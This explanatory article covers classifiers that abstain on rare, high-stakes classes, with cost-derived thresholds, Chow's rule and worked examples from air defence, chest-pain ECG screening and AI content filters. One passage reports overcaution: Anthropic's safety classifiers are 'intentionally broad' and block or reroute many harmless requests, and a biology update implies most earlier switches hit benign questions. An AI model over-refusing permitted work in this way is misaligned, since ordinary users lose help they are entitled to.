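# When a classifier should abstain: rare classes with catastrophic error costs

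## Rare classes, unequal errors and the option not to decide

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a trained computer model, that sorts cases into classes. Most classifiers must answer every time, but some can abstain and leave the case to a person, a further test or another model. The option to abstain matters most when one class is very rare and a mistake about it can kill people. This happens in air defence, emergency medicine and the filters that stop AI systems from helping with serious crimes.

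In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing its crew of two. The battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) describes a 62-year-old man in Sweden who came to an emergency department with chest pain and a blocked coronary artery. An AI model later scored his electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity) at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model raises an alarm only above 0.5. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user who eight months later killed people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight of them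 according to the broadcaster DW. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company banned the account after human review but did not alert the police.

Each of these systems exists to find a rare class, a category that seldom occurs and in which errors do great harm, such as incoming missiles, blocked arteries or users who mean to kill. A miss is a rare-class case that the system treats as ordinary, as the model did with the Swedish patient. A false alarm is the reverse, as with the Tornado. The two errors seldom do equal harm. A false alarm about an artery may lead to an unnecessary examination, while a miss can be fatal. In air defence either error can kill, and false alarms still happen. The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026) lists an American F/A-18 that an American cruiser shot down in December 2024, three F-15Es that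 Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026, and an F-16 that another US aircraft shot down on 4 December 2026. Which class is rare can also change from hour to hour. During a missile raid, friendly jets may be rarer than missiles.

A system can make both kinds of error often. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The tool rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. It also rated 65% of the non-urgent cases as too urgent, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

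### Why most alarms about a rare class can be false

Most classifiers work in two steps. They compute a score, a number that rises with the evidence for the rare class, and then compare it with a cut-off. How far to believe the resulting alarm depends on two quantities. The base rate, or prior, is the share of all cases that belong to the class before anyone has seen any evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one class than under the other. Bayes' rule combines them, most simply in the form of odds (rare cases set against ordinary ones):

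odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 cases are rare, and a classifier catches 99% of the rare cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the ordinary ones. It will produce about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an alarm is right about 1% of the time. An alarm is very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001), but it raises the odds that a case is rare only from about 1:100,000 to about 1:101. For an alarm to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000. At the same catch rate, that allows one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary cases, a hundredth of this classifier's rate.

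Overall accuracy is misleading here because it ranks a rule that misses every rare case above the classifier in the example. Labeling every case "ordinary" produces 10 errors in a million, an accuracy of 99.999%. The classifier makes about 1,000 errors, an accuracy of 99.9%.

The Swedish study shows the same arithmetic in real patients. Of 24,511 people with chest pain, 467 (1.9%) had a blocked artery. The AI model, Queen of Hearts, detected 52% of them, compared with 23% for the standard ECG criteria. Its alarms had a likelihood ratio of 53, which raised the odds of a blocked artery from about 1 to 51 to about even, and 243 of its 480 alarms were correct. That is a good result for a tool that reads only the ECG. Yet the model classified 24,050 patients correctly, just six more than a rule that never raised an alarm would have.

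| Cut-off | Blocked arteries found | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | 284 | 183 | 585 | 96.9% |
| Above 0.50 | 243 | 224 | 237 | 98.1% |
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 467 | 0 | 98.1% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.10 finds 41 more blocked arteries but produces 348 more false alarms. Accuracy then drops below that of the rule that flags nobody, because accuracy counts all errors equally. Whether to lower the cut-off is a judgement about how many false alarms a hospital would accept to find one more blocked artery.

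The base rate depends on which cases reach the classifier, and that depends partly on other people's decisions. Swedish ambulance services take patients with the clearest ECG signs straight to specialist care, so the emergency department sees fewer blocked arteries, and those it sees are probably harder to detect. If one patient in ten had a blocked artery and the likelihood ratio stayed at 53, about 85% of alarms would be correct instead of 51%.

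### Declining to answer

A classifier abstains when it does not assign a class to a case, which much of the literature calls rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with two components, a predictor that predicts a class h(x) for a case x and a rejector that accepts or blocks the prediction. The model returns h(x) if the prediction is accepted and ∅ if it is blocked.

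A classifier may abstain for two reasons. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot tell which class a case belongs to, often because the classes overlap. More training data may not help, since two patients can have near-identical traces even though their arteries are in different conditions. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data, so the model has little basis for any answer, even if its confidence score is high.

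The simplest rejector is a limit on confidence. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model estimates a probability for each class and abstains if the largest one is below a limit t. Raising t should lower the error rate among answered cases, but it leaves more cases unanswered. Chow's rule, the classic result in the field, gives the best limit for a given penalty for abstaining. With two classes and one score, the limits form a threshold pair. The classifier answers "ordinary" below the lower limit and "rare" above the upper one, and abstains in between.

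A classifier defers when it abstains and passes the case to a named person, test or model. OpenAI's automated system deferred when it passed the Tumbler Ridge account to human reviewers.

Lindow and colleagues did not test such an arrangement, but the published Swedish counts are detailed enough to calculate its effect. Suppose Queen of Hearts abstained on scores between 0.10 and 0.50. It would refer 389 patients to a doctor, including 41 with a blocked artery, among them the man who scored 0.49. It would decide the other 24,122 cases itself, giving a coverage (the share of cases decided by the classifier) of 98.4%. Selective risk, the error rate among the decided cases with all classes pooled, would be 1.7%, compared with 1.9% without abstention.

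That looks like a small improvement with little downside, and it might be a large one for the 41 patients. The model would still decide 426 cases of blocked artery and get 183 (43%) wrong. Selective risk barely reflects these errors because almost 24,000 patients without a blocked artery dominate the average. The class-conditional selective error, which is the error rate among decided cases that truly belong to a given class, has to be calculated separately.

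Anyone setting such limits also needs to know what the scores mean. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance belong to the class. Queen of Hearts scores are not calibrated in these patients. Of the 128 people who scored between 0.30 and 0.50, only 13 (10%) had a blocked artery. The score is still useful for ranking patients, but a hospital would have to choose its limits from a calibration set, meaning labelled cases that show what happened to patients at each score, instead of reading 0.4 as a 40% chance.

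### What happens to a case that nobody decides

When the classifier abstains, the aircraft is still approaching and the patient still has chest pain. Whatever happens to them if nobody makes a decision is the default action. Because there is always a default, abstention is never neutral, and a bad default can do as much harm as a wrong answer.

In air defence the usual default is to hold fire, which treats an undecided track as ordinary. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, if they had delayed, the Tornado's track would probably have changed category as its flight path changed. Waiting would then have saved two lives, but if the track had really been a missile heading for the battery, the crew might have died because they waited.

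An "unknown" label does not by itself stop a crew from firing, however. In December 2024, after equipment failures, two F/A-18s appeared on the screens of the cruiser USS Gettysburg as "unknown" contacts, and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship fired at both jets, destroying one, and the missile aimed at the other passed one or two plane lengths behind it, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. Nobody died, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) states. Once a ship has begun an engagement, holding fire is no longer the default, and inaction lets the engagement continue. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigators'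 finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The default for chest pain is to keep the patient and test again, which postpones the decision. When doctors cannot exclude a high-risk cause, the general recommendation is 6 to 12 hours of observation, according to *A systematic review of the applicability of emergency department assessment*. Only 15% to 25% of those patients turn out to have such a cause. Much of the testing measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors repeat the test because the level can take time to rise. In *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed 64,404 patients in Western Australia. Of the 6,258 who had a second troponin test, 217 tested positive after a negative first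 result, a warning that a system relying on one test would have missed.

Delay can also harm patients, though. Among the Swedish patients with a blocked artery who had an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries), those Queen of Hearts would have flagged waited a median of 2.8 hours for it, compared with 19 hours for those it would not have flagged. The doctors treating them did not have the model's output, so the gap presumably reflects how obvious each case was. The 19-hour wait still gives an idea of how long "test again" can last for someone who needs immediate treatment.

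A filter for dangerous requests typically refuses uncertain cases, treating them as members of the rare class. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a milder variant. Classifiers check every request to the company's Fable 5 and 5.1 models for content such as attack software and hazardous biology. A flagged request goes to a less capable model by default, but the conversation pauses if the user has turned switching off. Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad", and they also flag harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, with much of the reduction in everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. If the switches that disappeared were false alarms, as the company's description implies,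 more than four in five of the earlier switches had affected harmless requests. In cybersecurity, the company moved the other way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags benign coding requests more often.

One organisation can also set opposite defaults for different actions. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a breach of the usage rules was enough for OpenAI to ban the account, but a report to the police required signs of credible and imminent planning. Without those signs, the default was to tell nobody. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today.

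## From error costs to two thresholds

A hospital that keeps a patient with an uncertain diagnosis overnight has judged that missing a heart attack would be worse than wasting a bed. Decision theory turns such judgements into probability thresholds. Once someone has stated how bad each kind of mistake is and how bad it is to leave a case undecided, arithmetic gives the two thresholds.

### Deriving the limits

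Let p be the probability that a case belongs to the rare class, given the evidence. The system can clear the case (treat it as ordinary), act on it (treat it as rare) or abstain. A miss costs M, a false alarm costs F and an abstention costs A, all in the same unit, and correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose for now that whoever receives an abstained case always gets it right and that the wait does no harm. The expected costs are:

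- clear: pM
- act: (1 − p)F
- abstain: A

The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. Clearing beats abstaining if pM < A, which means p < A/M. Acting beats abstaining if (1 − p)F < A, which means p > 1 − A/F. The system should abstain when p is between these two thresholds.

Abstaining is worthwhile only if its cost, A, is less than MF/(M + F). A system that had to decide every case would switch from clearing to acting at p = F/(M + F), where both options have an expected cost of MF/(M + F). At any other p, one of the two options has a lower expected cost than this. If A is not below MF/(M + F), there is no range of p in which abstaining is the best option, and the single threshold F/(M + F) is enough.

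With M = 10,000, F = 10 and A = 1, the system clears cases below 0.0001, acts on those above 0.9 and abstains in between. Without the option to abstain, it would act on everything above about 0.001. So across most of the middle zone, abstaining replaces acting and reduces false alarms.

If M rises to 10 million, the lower limit drops to 0.0000001, but the upper limit stays at 0.9 because it does not depend on M. Making a miss a thousand times worse can therefore send cases to review that the system would have cleared, but it does not make the system act on any more cases. This follows from assuming that review is perfect and harmless, so that it prevents a miss as surely as acting does.

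### Chow's rule and Elkan's threshold

The idea of an optimal rejection rule goes back to work on machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the best way to recognise characters corrupted by worn type or noisy equipment. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, related the error rate to the share of cases rejected.

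In its usual form, Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad. Set M = F = 1 and write c for the cost of abstaining. The system then abstains when p lies between c and 1 − c, which is possible only if c is below 0.5. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the same rule as a confidence threshold that depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. Equal error costs do not suit a rare and dangerous class, because with c = 0.2 the system would clear a patient with a 19% chance of a heart attack.

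*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers unequal costs but not abstention. It starts from a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of each decision for each true class. The best decision has the lowest expected cost, even if it treats the less probable class as the true one. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With two classes and free correct decisions, the classifier should predict the rare class when its probability exceeds F/(M + F), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If correct decisions also have costs, F and M are instead how much more each error costs than the correct decision would have.

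In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021), Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues proved that Chow's rule is equivalent to running two cost-sensitive classifiers, with thresholds of c and 1 − c, and abstaining where they disagree. The same construction works for unequal costs, with thresholds of A/M and 1 − A/F. A system therefore only has to determine which side of each threshold p lies on, not the exact value of p.

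### When waiting does harm

Waiting costs a healthy patient some time, but it can cost a patient with a blocked artery part of the heart. Zhang and Hu (2013), in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, therefore allow one cost for rejecting an ordinary case and another for rejecting a rare one. Call them A₀ and A₁. Abstaining now costs (1 − p)A₀ + pA₁ on average, and the same comparisons as before give new limits:

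clear if p < A₀ / (A₀ + M − A₁)

act if p > (F − A₀) / (F − A₀ + A₁)

The middle zone exists only if A₀/F + A₁/M is less than 1. The table keeps F at 10 and A₀ at 1.

| Cost of a miss (M) | Cost of abstaining on a rare case (A₁) | Clear below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.00011 | 0.0089 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9 |
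| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00000011 | 0.000009 |

The upper limit is very sensitive to the harm caused by delay. If delaying the response to a true emergency does just 1% as much harm as missing it, the system should act at a probability of about 8% instead of 90%. If the harm of waiting grows in proportion to the harm of a miss, as in the last row, both limits fall and the system acts on cases that are almost certainly ordinary.

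That may be acceptable when acting means an extra scan, but not when it means firing a missile. In the missile case, though, F is also measured in lives. Setting M and F to 10,000 and A₁ to 1,000 brings the upper limit back to about 0.91.

A reviewer's mistakes have much the same effect as a harmful delay. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the expected cost of these mistakes to the cost of the review. If the reviewer misjudges 5% of cases in each class, abstaining on a rare case in the first example costs 501 instead of 1, and the upper limit falls from 0.9 to about 0.017. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out similar limits for imperfect medical tests in 1980.

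### Limits too low to check

A rule that clears cases with a predicted probability below 0.0001 is reliable only if those probabilities are accurate. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 10,000 cleared cases belongs to the rare class, a designer would need about 30,000 labelled cleared cases, none of them from that class. A limit of 0.0000001 would require about 30 million.

In the Swedish chest-pain study, Queen of Hearts scored 23,642 patients at 0.10 or lower, and 0.77% of them had a blocked artery. That is 77 times the 0.0001 limit. A hospital with the error costs in the first example could not clear that group on the ECG score alone.

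*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a calibrated classifier lets its users move the threshold whenever the cost ratio or the mix of classes changes. A classifier tuned to work well at one threshold can be very unreliable at others, so raising M moves the lower limit into a range where the classifier may never have been checked. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* also shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better on satellite-type remote-sensing images. Needing to know only which side of a limit p lies on helps when the limit is 0.8, but it helps very little at 0.0000001, because the data cannot show which side p is on.

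Even a huge calibration set would not rule out the model being wrong about a case. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes this argument about scientific risk assessments, which give the probability of a disaster assuming that their main argument is correct. Suppose a classifier gives a case a probability of one in 100 million, below the limit of one in 10 million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model does not apply to this kind of case. If the true probability would then be one in 1,000, the overall probability is about one in a million, ten times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model does not apply, which the score does not include.

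*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. Using published error rates in scientific papers as a rough guide, it puts the chance of a flaw in the collider's safety assessment at roughly one in 10 or one in 100. The risk from the collider is at most this high and probably much lower, since the collider could be safe even if the assessment is flawed. The same reasoning still suggests that a classifier's score of one in 100 million should rarely count as a reason to clear a case.

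### When the rule defers everything

As M grows, A/M approaches zero, and eventually no case is safe enough to clear. The earlier classifier screens a million cases, catches 99% of the 10 rare ones and raises about 1,010 alarms, about 1% of them correct. A case without an alarm has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being one of the rare ones.

With M = 10,000, F = 10 and A = 1, the rule sends the 1,010 alarms to a reviewer and clears the rest. With M = 10 million, it sends all one million cases to the reviewer, which makes the classifier useless even though its accuracy is unchanged. The classifier misses 0.1 rare cases on average, which now costs 1,000,000, while reviewing the 998,990 cases without an alarm costs 998,990.

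*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a general version of this problem. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability at which people should start to worry. The paper uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch, and considers an objection in the spirit of NASA's response to them: "When do you want us to launch – never?" The objection is that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough claimed disaster could prohibit almost anything. The paper accepts this and replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. It adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

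That second reply does not apply to a classifier for a rare class, because the probabilities really are tiny for almost every case. The objection therefore holds in full. In practice, a shortage of reviewers is usually what limits the damage.

A benchmark by Singh and colleagues suggests that a classifier may defer most cases even when error costs are modest. They tested 15 data sets, including credit, fraud and medical data, with a miss costing 10 and a false alarm costing 1. Their method lists the classes it cannot rule out for each case and defers unless exactly one remains. The cost-controlled version deferred 71.9% of cases on average. Its reported cost was 0.021 per case, compared with 0.340 for a single threshold at F/(M + F), but the lower figure seems to leave out the cost of reviews. If each review cost 0.5, reviewing 71.9% of cases would add 0.36. Elsewhere they report a saving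 at that review cost, with 0.313 for deferral and 0.510 for the threshold, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

They also found that raising the cost of a miss from 5 to 50 raised the break-even cost of a review from 0.82 to 4.35. The theory predicts an increase, but 4.35 is too high. Treating a case as rare costs at most 1 in this set-up, so a review that costs more than 1 is never worthwhile. The single threshold used for comparison must have performed badly, probably because the estimated probabilities were poor near its very low cut-off.

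### Can anyone put a number on a catastrophe?

Many people would refuse to say how many wasted hospital beds equal one death. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) makes the more technical objection that a cost for rejection is hard to state when the errors come in different physical units, such as a doctor's minutes and a patient's life.

Costs can also be incoherent. Elkan examines the cost matrix for a standard German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad borrower, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to correct decisions. But once a bank refuses a loan, its cash flow is the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two costs of refusal have to be equal. The matrix counts lost profit as a cost in one place but doesn't count earned profit as a gain in another. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from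 the same baseline, the situation before the decision. The same rule applies to abstention. If A includes business lost while a payment waits, F has to include business lost when the bank refuses it.

We can assign numbers to the costs without pricing a life in dollars, though, because only the ratios between them matter. As Elkan notes, multiplying all the costs by the same amount doesn't change any decision. A lower limit of 0.0001 means that one miss is as bad as 10,000 reviews, and a doctor can disagree with that without knowing any economics.

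A hospital that doesn't state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still implies a ratio when it chooses a cut-off. In the Swedish data, lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.10 would cause about 8.5 more false alarms for each extra blocked artery found. A hospital that keeps the cut-off at 0.50 is therefore acting as if a miss were less than 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which very few cardiologists would endorse explicitly.

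M may also not need a precise estimate. In the million-case example, any value from about 100 to just under 10 million leads the system to review the alarms and clear the rest. Two people could disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the cost of a miss and still run the same system. This much tolerance is unusual and arises because that classifier has only two possible outputs. With a continuous score, every change in M moves some cases across a threshold, but it is still worth counting them before arguing about M.

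*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends rough probabilities on similar grounds. Risk managers often have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgements, and the results are imprecise and contested. The paper argues that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait for better numbers, but it doesn't justify trusting a limit of 0.0000001.

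### Budgets and error limits

A hospital may not know how many reviews it would accept to avoid one missed heart attack, but it does know how many reviews its doctors can do in a day. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, let a classifier abstain without penalty on up to a fixed share of cases, a version Chow had already considered in 1957. With equal error costs, the best rule is to abstain on the cases with p closest to 0.5 until that share is reached, breaking ties at random. A fixed cost of abstention would give the same rule. The designer doesn't have to name that cost, but has to estimate from data the limits on p between which the classifier abstains. Unlabelled cases are enough to estimate how many will fall between the limits, which helps when labelled rare cases are scarce.

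With unequal costs, the system should rank cases by the expected cost of the best forced decision, which is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F, and send the highest-ranked cases for review. The budget then implies a cost per review equal to the saving from the last one. In the million-case example with M = 10,000, reviewing an alarm saves about 9.9, while reviewing a case without one saves about 0.001. A team that can handle 1,000 reviews a day will use them all on alarms. If its capacity doubles, about 990 of the 2,000 reviews will go to cases without an alarm and save almost nothing.

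A budget stops the system from deferring everything, however large M is, but it does not remove the need to compare misses with false alarms. *MOBA* (2019) notes that models with a cap on abstention still require the costs of the two errors, or at least their ratio.

The other common approach is to set a maximum error rate and abstain as little as possible while staying within it. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues obtain error guarantees through conformal prediction, which sets limits from labelled cases without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. The section on few rare examples covers how many cases this takes. A limit on errors is easier to explain to a regulator than a value placed on lives, but if the class is rare enough, a cap on selective risk alone would permit a system that clears every case. Separate limits for misses and false alarms prevent this, although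 Zhang and Hu warn that arbitrarily chosen limits can conflict.

Franc and colleagues proved that these approaches are closely related by comparing three problems: minimising total cost given a fixed cost for rejection, maximising coverage given a cap on selective risk, and minimising selective risk given a minimum coverage. In each problem, an optimal system picks the class with the lowest expected cost, then accepts that decision if its expected cost is below a threshold and rejects it if above. It may need to randomise if the two are equal. In the first problem, the threshold is the rejection cost. In the other two, it follows from the risk cap or minimum coverage and the distribution of cases.

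So a hospital that sets a budget also sets a cost for abstaining, even if it doesn't mean to. The theorem is less useful for rare classes because it assumes the probabilities are known and takes the costs of the two errors as given in all three problems. It also pools the classes, so it does not cover separate error limits for each class or a delay that harms only true emergencies.

### Rules for unknown costs

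In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) try to do without the error costs as well, by capping the share of each class on which a system may abstain. Their method starts with a very wide middle zone and narrows it from both ends until abstentions fall within both caps.

The researchers compared the new method with an older one that caps only the overall abstention rate. On one data set, where 8% of cases were positive, the older method had an overall cap of 30% and treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. It abstained on 73% of the rare cases and got only 26% of the rest right. With a cap of 30% on each class, the new method abstained on 28% of the rare cases and got 83% of the rest right. Much of that gap came from treating the two errors as equally bad. When the researchers set the older method to treat a miss as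 twice as bad as a false alarm, it got 73% right, though it still abstained on 42% of the rare cases. Someone also has to choose the two caps, which seems hard to do without some view of how bad each error is.

*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) goes further and learns a threshold for each class without any costs or caps from the user. Instead, it requires the rejected region to have a certain kind of randomness. Zhang and Hu choose the thresholds that maximise normalised mutual information, a measure of how much the system's outputs reveal about the true classes. This measure automatically gives extra weight to a small class. It also yields "equivalent" costs, which Zhang and Hu call objective because they depend only on the data, and offer as a reference for people who have to set costs themselves. They may be useful for that purpose, but two data sets with the same class frequencies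 and scores would receive the same costs, even if the rare class was junk email in one and incoming missiles in the other.

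## How the base rate moves the thresholds: identifying aircraft as friend or foe

The limits derived from error costs apply to p, the probability that a case belongs to the rare class given the evidence. An air-defence crew has only sensor readings, some more typical of friends and some of enemies, and a rough idea of how many of each are flying. Someone therefore has to convert a limit on p into a rule about readings before the crew can use it, and the conversion depends on the base rate. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked through this conversion at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that serves the US Department of Defense.

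### Ranking the readings

Ralston's example has four sources of identification. IFF (identification friend or foe) is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The others are visual observation, a sensor that tries to recognise the aircraft type without the aircraft's cooperation, and a data network that carries identifications made elsewhere. Ralston invented the performance figures. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from them, and a ratio above 1 is evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

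| Source | Reading | Share of friends | Share of hostiles | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | reply | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| IFF | no reply | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Visual | friend | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Visual | hostile | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Visual | cannot identify | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Type recognition | friend | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Type recognition | hostile | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Type recognition | cannot identify | 55% | 60% | 1.1 |
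| Network | friend | 70% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Network | hostile | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Network | no identification | 25% | 75% | 3 |

The network recognises most friends, so its failure to identify an aircraft is also some evidence that the aircraft is hostile. A missing identification (3) is nearly as strong evidence as an explicit "hostile" (4). A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence, because 40% of friends also fail to reply.

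The four sources can produce 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combined readings. If the sources err independently, the likelihood ratio of a combined reading is the product of its four parts. The most suspicious reading has a ratio of 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270 and occurs when an aircraft doesn't answer IFF and the other three sources all indicate that it is hostile. The most reassuring reading has a ratio of about 1/1,700.

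This calculation depends heavily on independence. A network report may repeat an earlier visual sighting, and multiplying the two would count one observation twice. Ralston acknowledges this, but assumes negligible correlation to keep the example simple and lists partial correlation as a topic for further research.

There are about 10 quadrillion ways to choose which of the 54 readings should count as hostile, but only 55 are worth considering. The most cautious rule never declares anything hostile. The second does so only on the reading with the highest likelihood ratio, the third adds the reading with the second highest, and so on until every aircraft counts as hostile. No other rule can catch more hostiles than one of these without endangering more friends. So far Ralston has used only the sensors' performance, so the ranking doesn't depend on how many enemies are present or how bad it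 would be to shoot down a friend.

### Choosing where to cut

Ralston uses five declarations, taken from a system then under development for Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend, and friend. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an attack. The three kinds of "unknown" are therefore degrees of abstention, and there are four thresholds instead of two.

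The boundary between "hostile" and "assume enemy" shows how all four work. Declaring a friend hostile costs more than labelling it "assume enemy", and labelling a hostile "assume enemy" costs more than declaring it hostile. The least costly rule is to declare an aircraft hostile when

likelihood ratio > (friends ÷ hostiles) × (extra cost of the wrong declaration for a friend ÷ extra cost of the weaker label for a hostile)

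In Ralston's main example, 90% of aircraft are friends, so the first factor is 9. The illustrative costs make the second factor 9 as well, so the threshold is 81. The same calculation gives 6.3, 1.8 and 0.9 for the other boundaries.

The sensors do not appear in this formula, so better sensors produce more readings above 81 but do not move the threshold. Engineers can measure the sensors, commanders can set the costs and intelligence staff can estimate the ratio of friends to hostiles, and when one of the three changes, nobody has to redo the other two. Ralston thought accurate sensor data would be the hardest of these to obtain, since performance varies with range, altitude and viewing angle. Costs would remain partly subjective because they include effects such as the political consequences of killing one's own side.

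With a cost ratio of 9, a crew should declare an aircraft hostile when the probability that it is hostile, given the evidence, exceeds 90% (odds of 9 to 1). This threshold is the same whether enemies are common or rare, but the base rate determines how much evidence the crew needs to reach it.

### When no evidence is strong enough

Ralston also considers skies with equal numbers of friends and foes, and skies where 99% of aircraft are friends, as might happen after several days of successful attacks on the enemy's air force. The table applies the formula to all three cases, using the invented sensor figures.

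| Friends among all aircraft | Likelihood ratio needed for "hostile" | Readings that qualify, of 54 | Hostiles declared hostile | Friends declared hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 11 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 13% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 891 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When 90% of aircraft are friends, the rule declares an aircraft hostile only if it fails to answer IFF, looks hostile to both an observer and the type-recognition sensor, and has no friendly identification on the network. Only 13% of true hostiles meet all four conditions. Another 65% are classed as "assume enemy", and 9% pass as friends. The rule rarely declares an aircraft hostile, but when it does, it is right about 96% of the time.

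At 99% friends, the threshold for declaring an aircraft hostile rises to 891, but the strongest possible reading is still 270. Even if all four sources indicate a hostile aircraft, the probability that it is hostile is only 73%, short of the required 90%, so "hostile" is never the best declaration. The other boundaries rise by the same factor, so nearly half of all true hostiles would be labeled "friend". With these sensors and costs, declaring an aircraft hostile is never the best choice once friends outnumber hostiles by more than 30 to 1.

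The battery never fires in this case because of the cost ratio as well as the base rate. A commander might reasonably object that an air-defence battery that can never fire provides little defence. If the cost ratio were 2.5 instead of 9, the threshold at 99% friends would be about 248, and the strongest reading would be enough to justify firing. The commander would then be accepting that more than a quarter of the aircraft attacked on that reading would be friendly.

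More evidence also helps. Ralston adds three sources: where the aircraft came from, whether anyone has seen it do something hostile, and whether it follows the flight corridors, speeds and altitudes set for friends. None is very good on its own, but together they raise the strongest possible ratio to 9,900, which is enough to declare an aircraft hostile even when there are up to 1,100 friends for every enemy. At the setting that catches half of all hostiles, the share of friends declared hostile falls from about 1% to about 0.2%. These figures again assume that the sources' errors are independent, which is harder to believe with more sources.

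### Caps that ignore the base rate

Some commanders may prefer to limit errors rather than state their costs. Ralston describes a variant in which the system may declare at most 1% of friendly aircraft hostile and at most 1% of hostile aircraft friendly. It makes declarations from both ends of the ranking inwards until the next reading would exceed a limit, and makes no declaration on the readings in between.

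Given the four sensors' figures, it would declare 49% of hostiles hostile and 62% of friends friendly. It would make no declaration for half of the hostiles and 37% of the friends, or 38% of all aircraft when 90% are friends. Ralston accepts that mediocre sensors can meet strict error limits only by declining to identify a large fraction of aircraft.

The caps have another weakness that matters more for a rare class. They fix the error rate within each class, so the cut-offs stay the same however few enemies there are. If 90% of aircraft are friendly, about 15% of those declared hostile would be friends, and if 99% are friendly, about two thirds would be. A cap of 1% protects each friendly pilot equally in both cases, but a crew that hears "hostile" should believe it only in the first.

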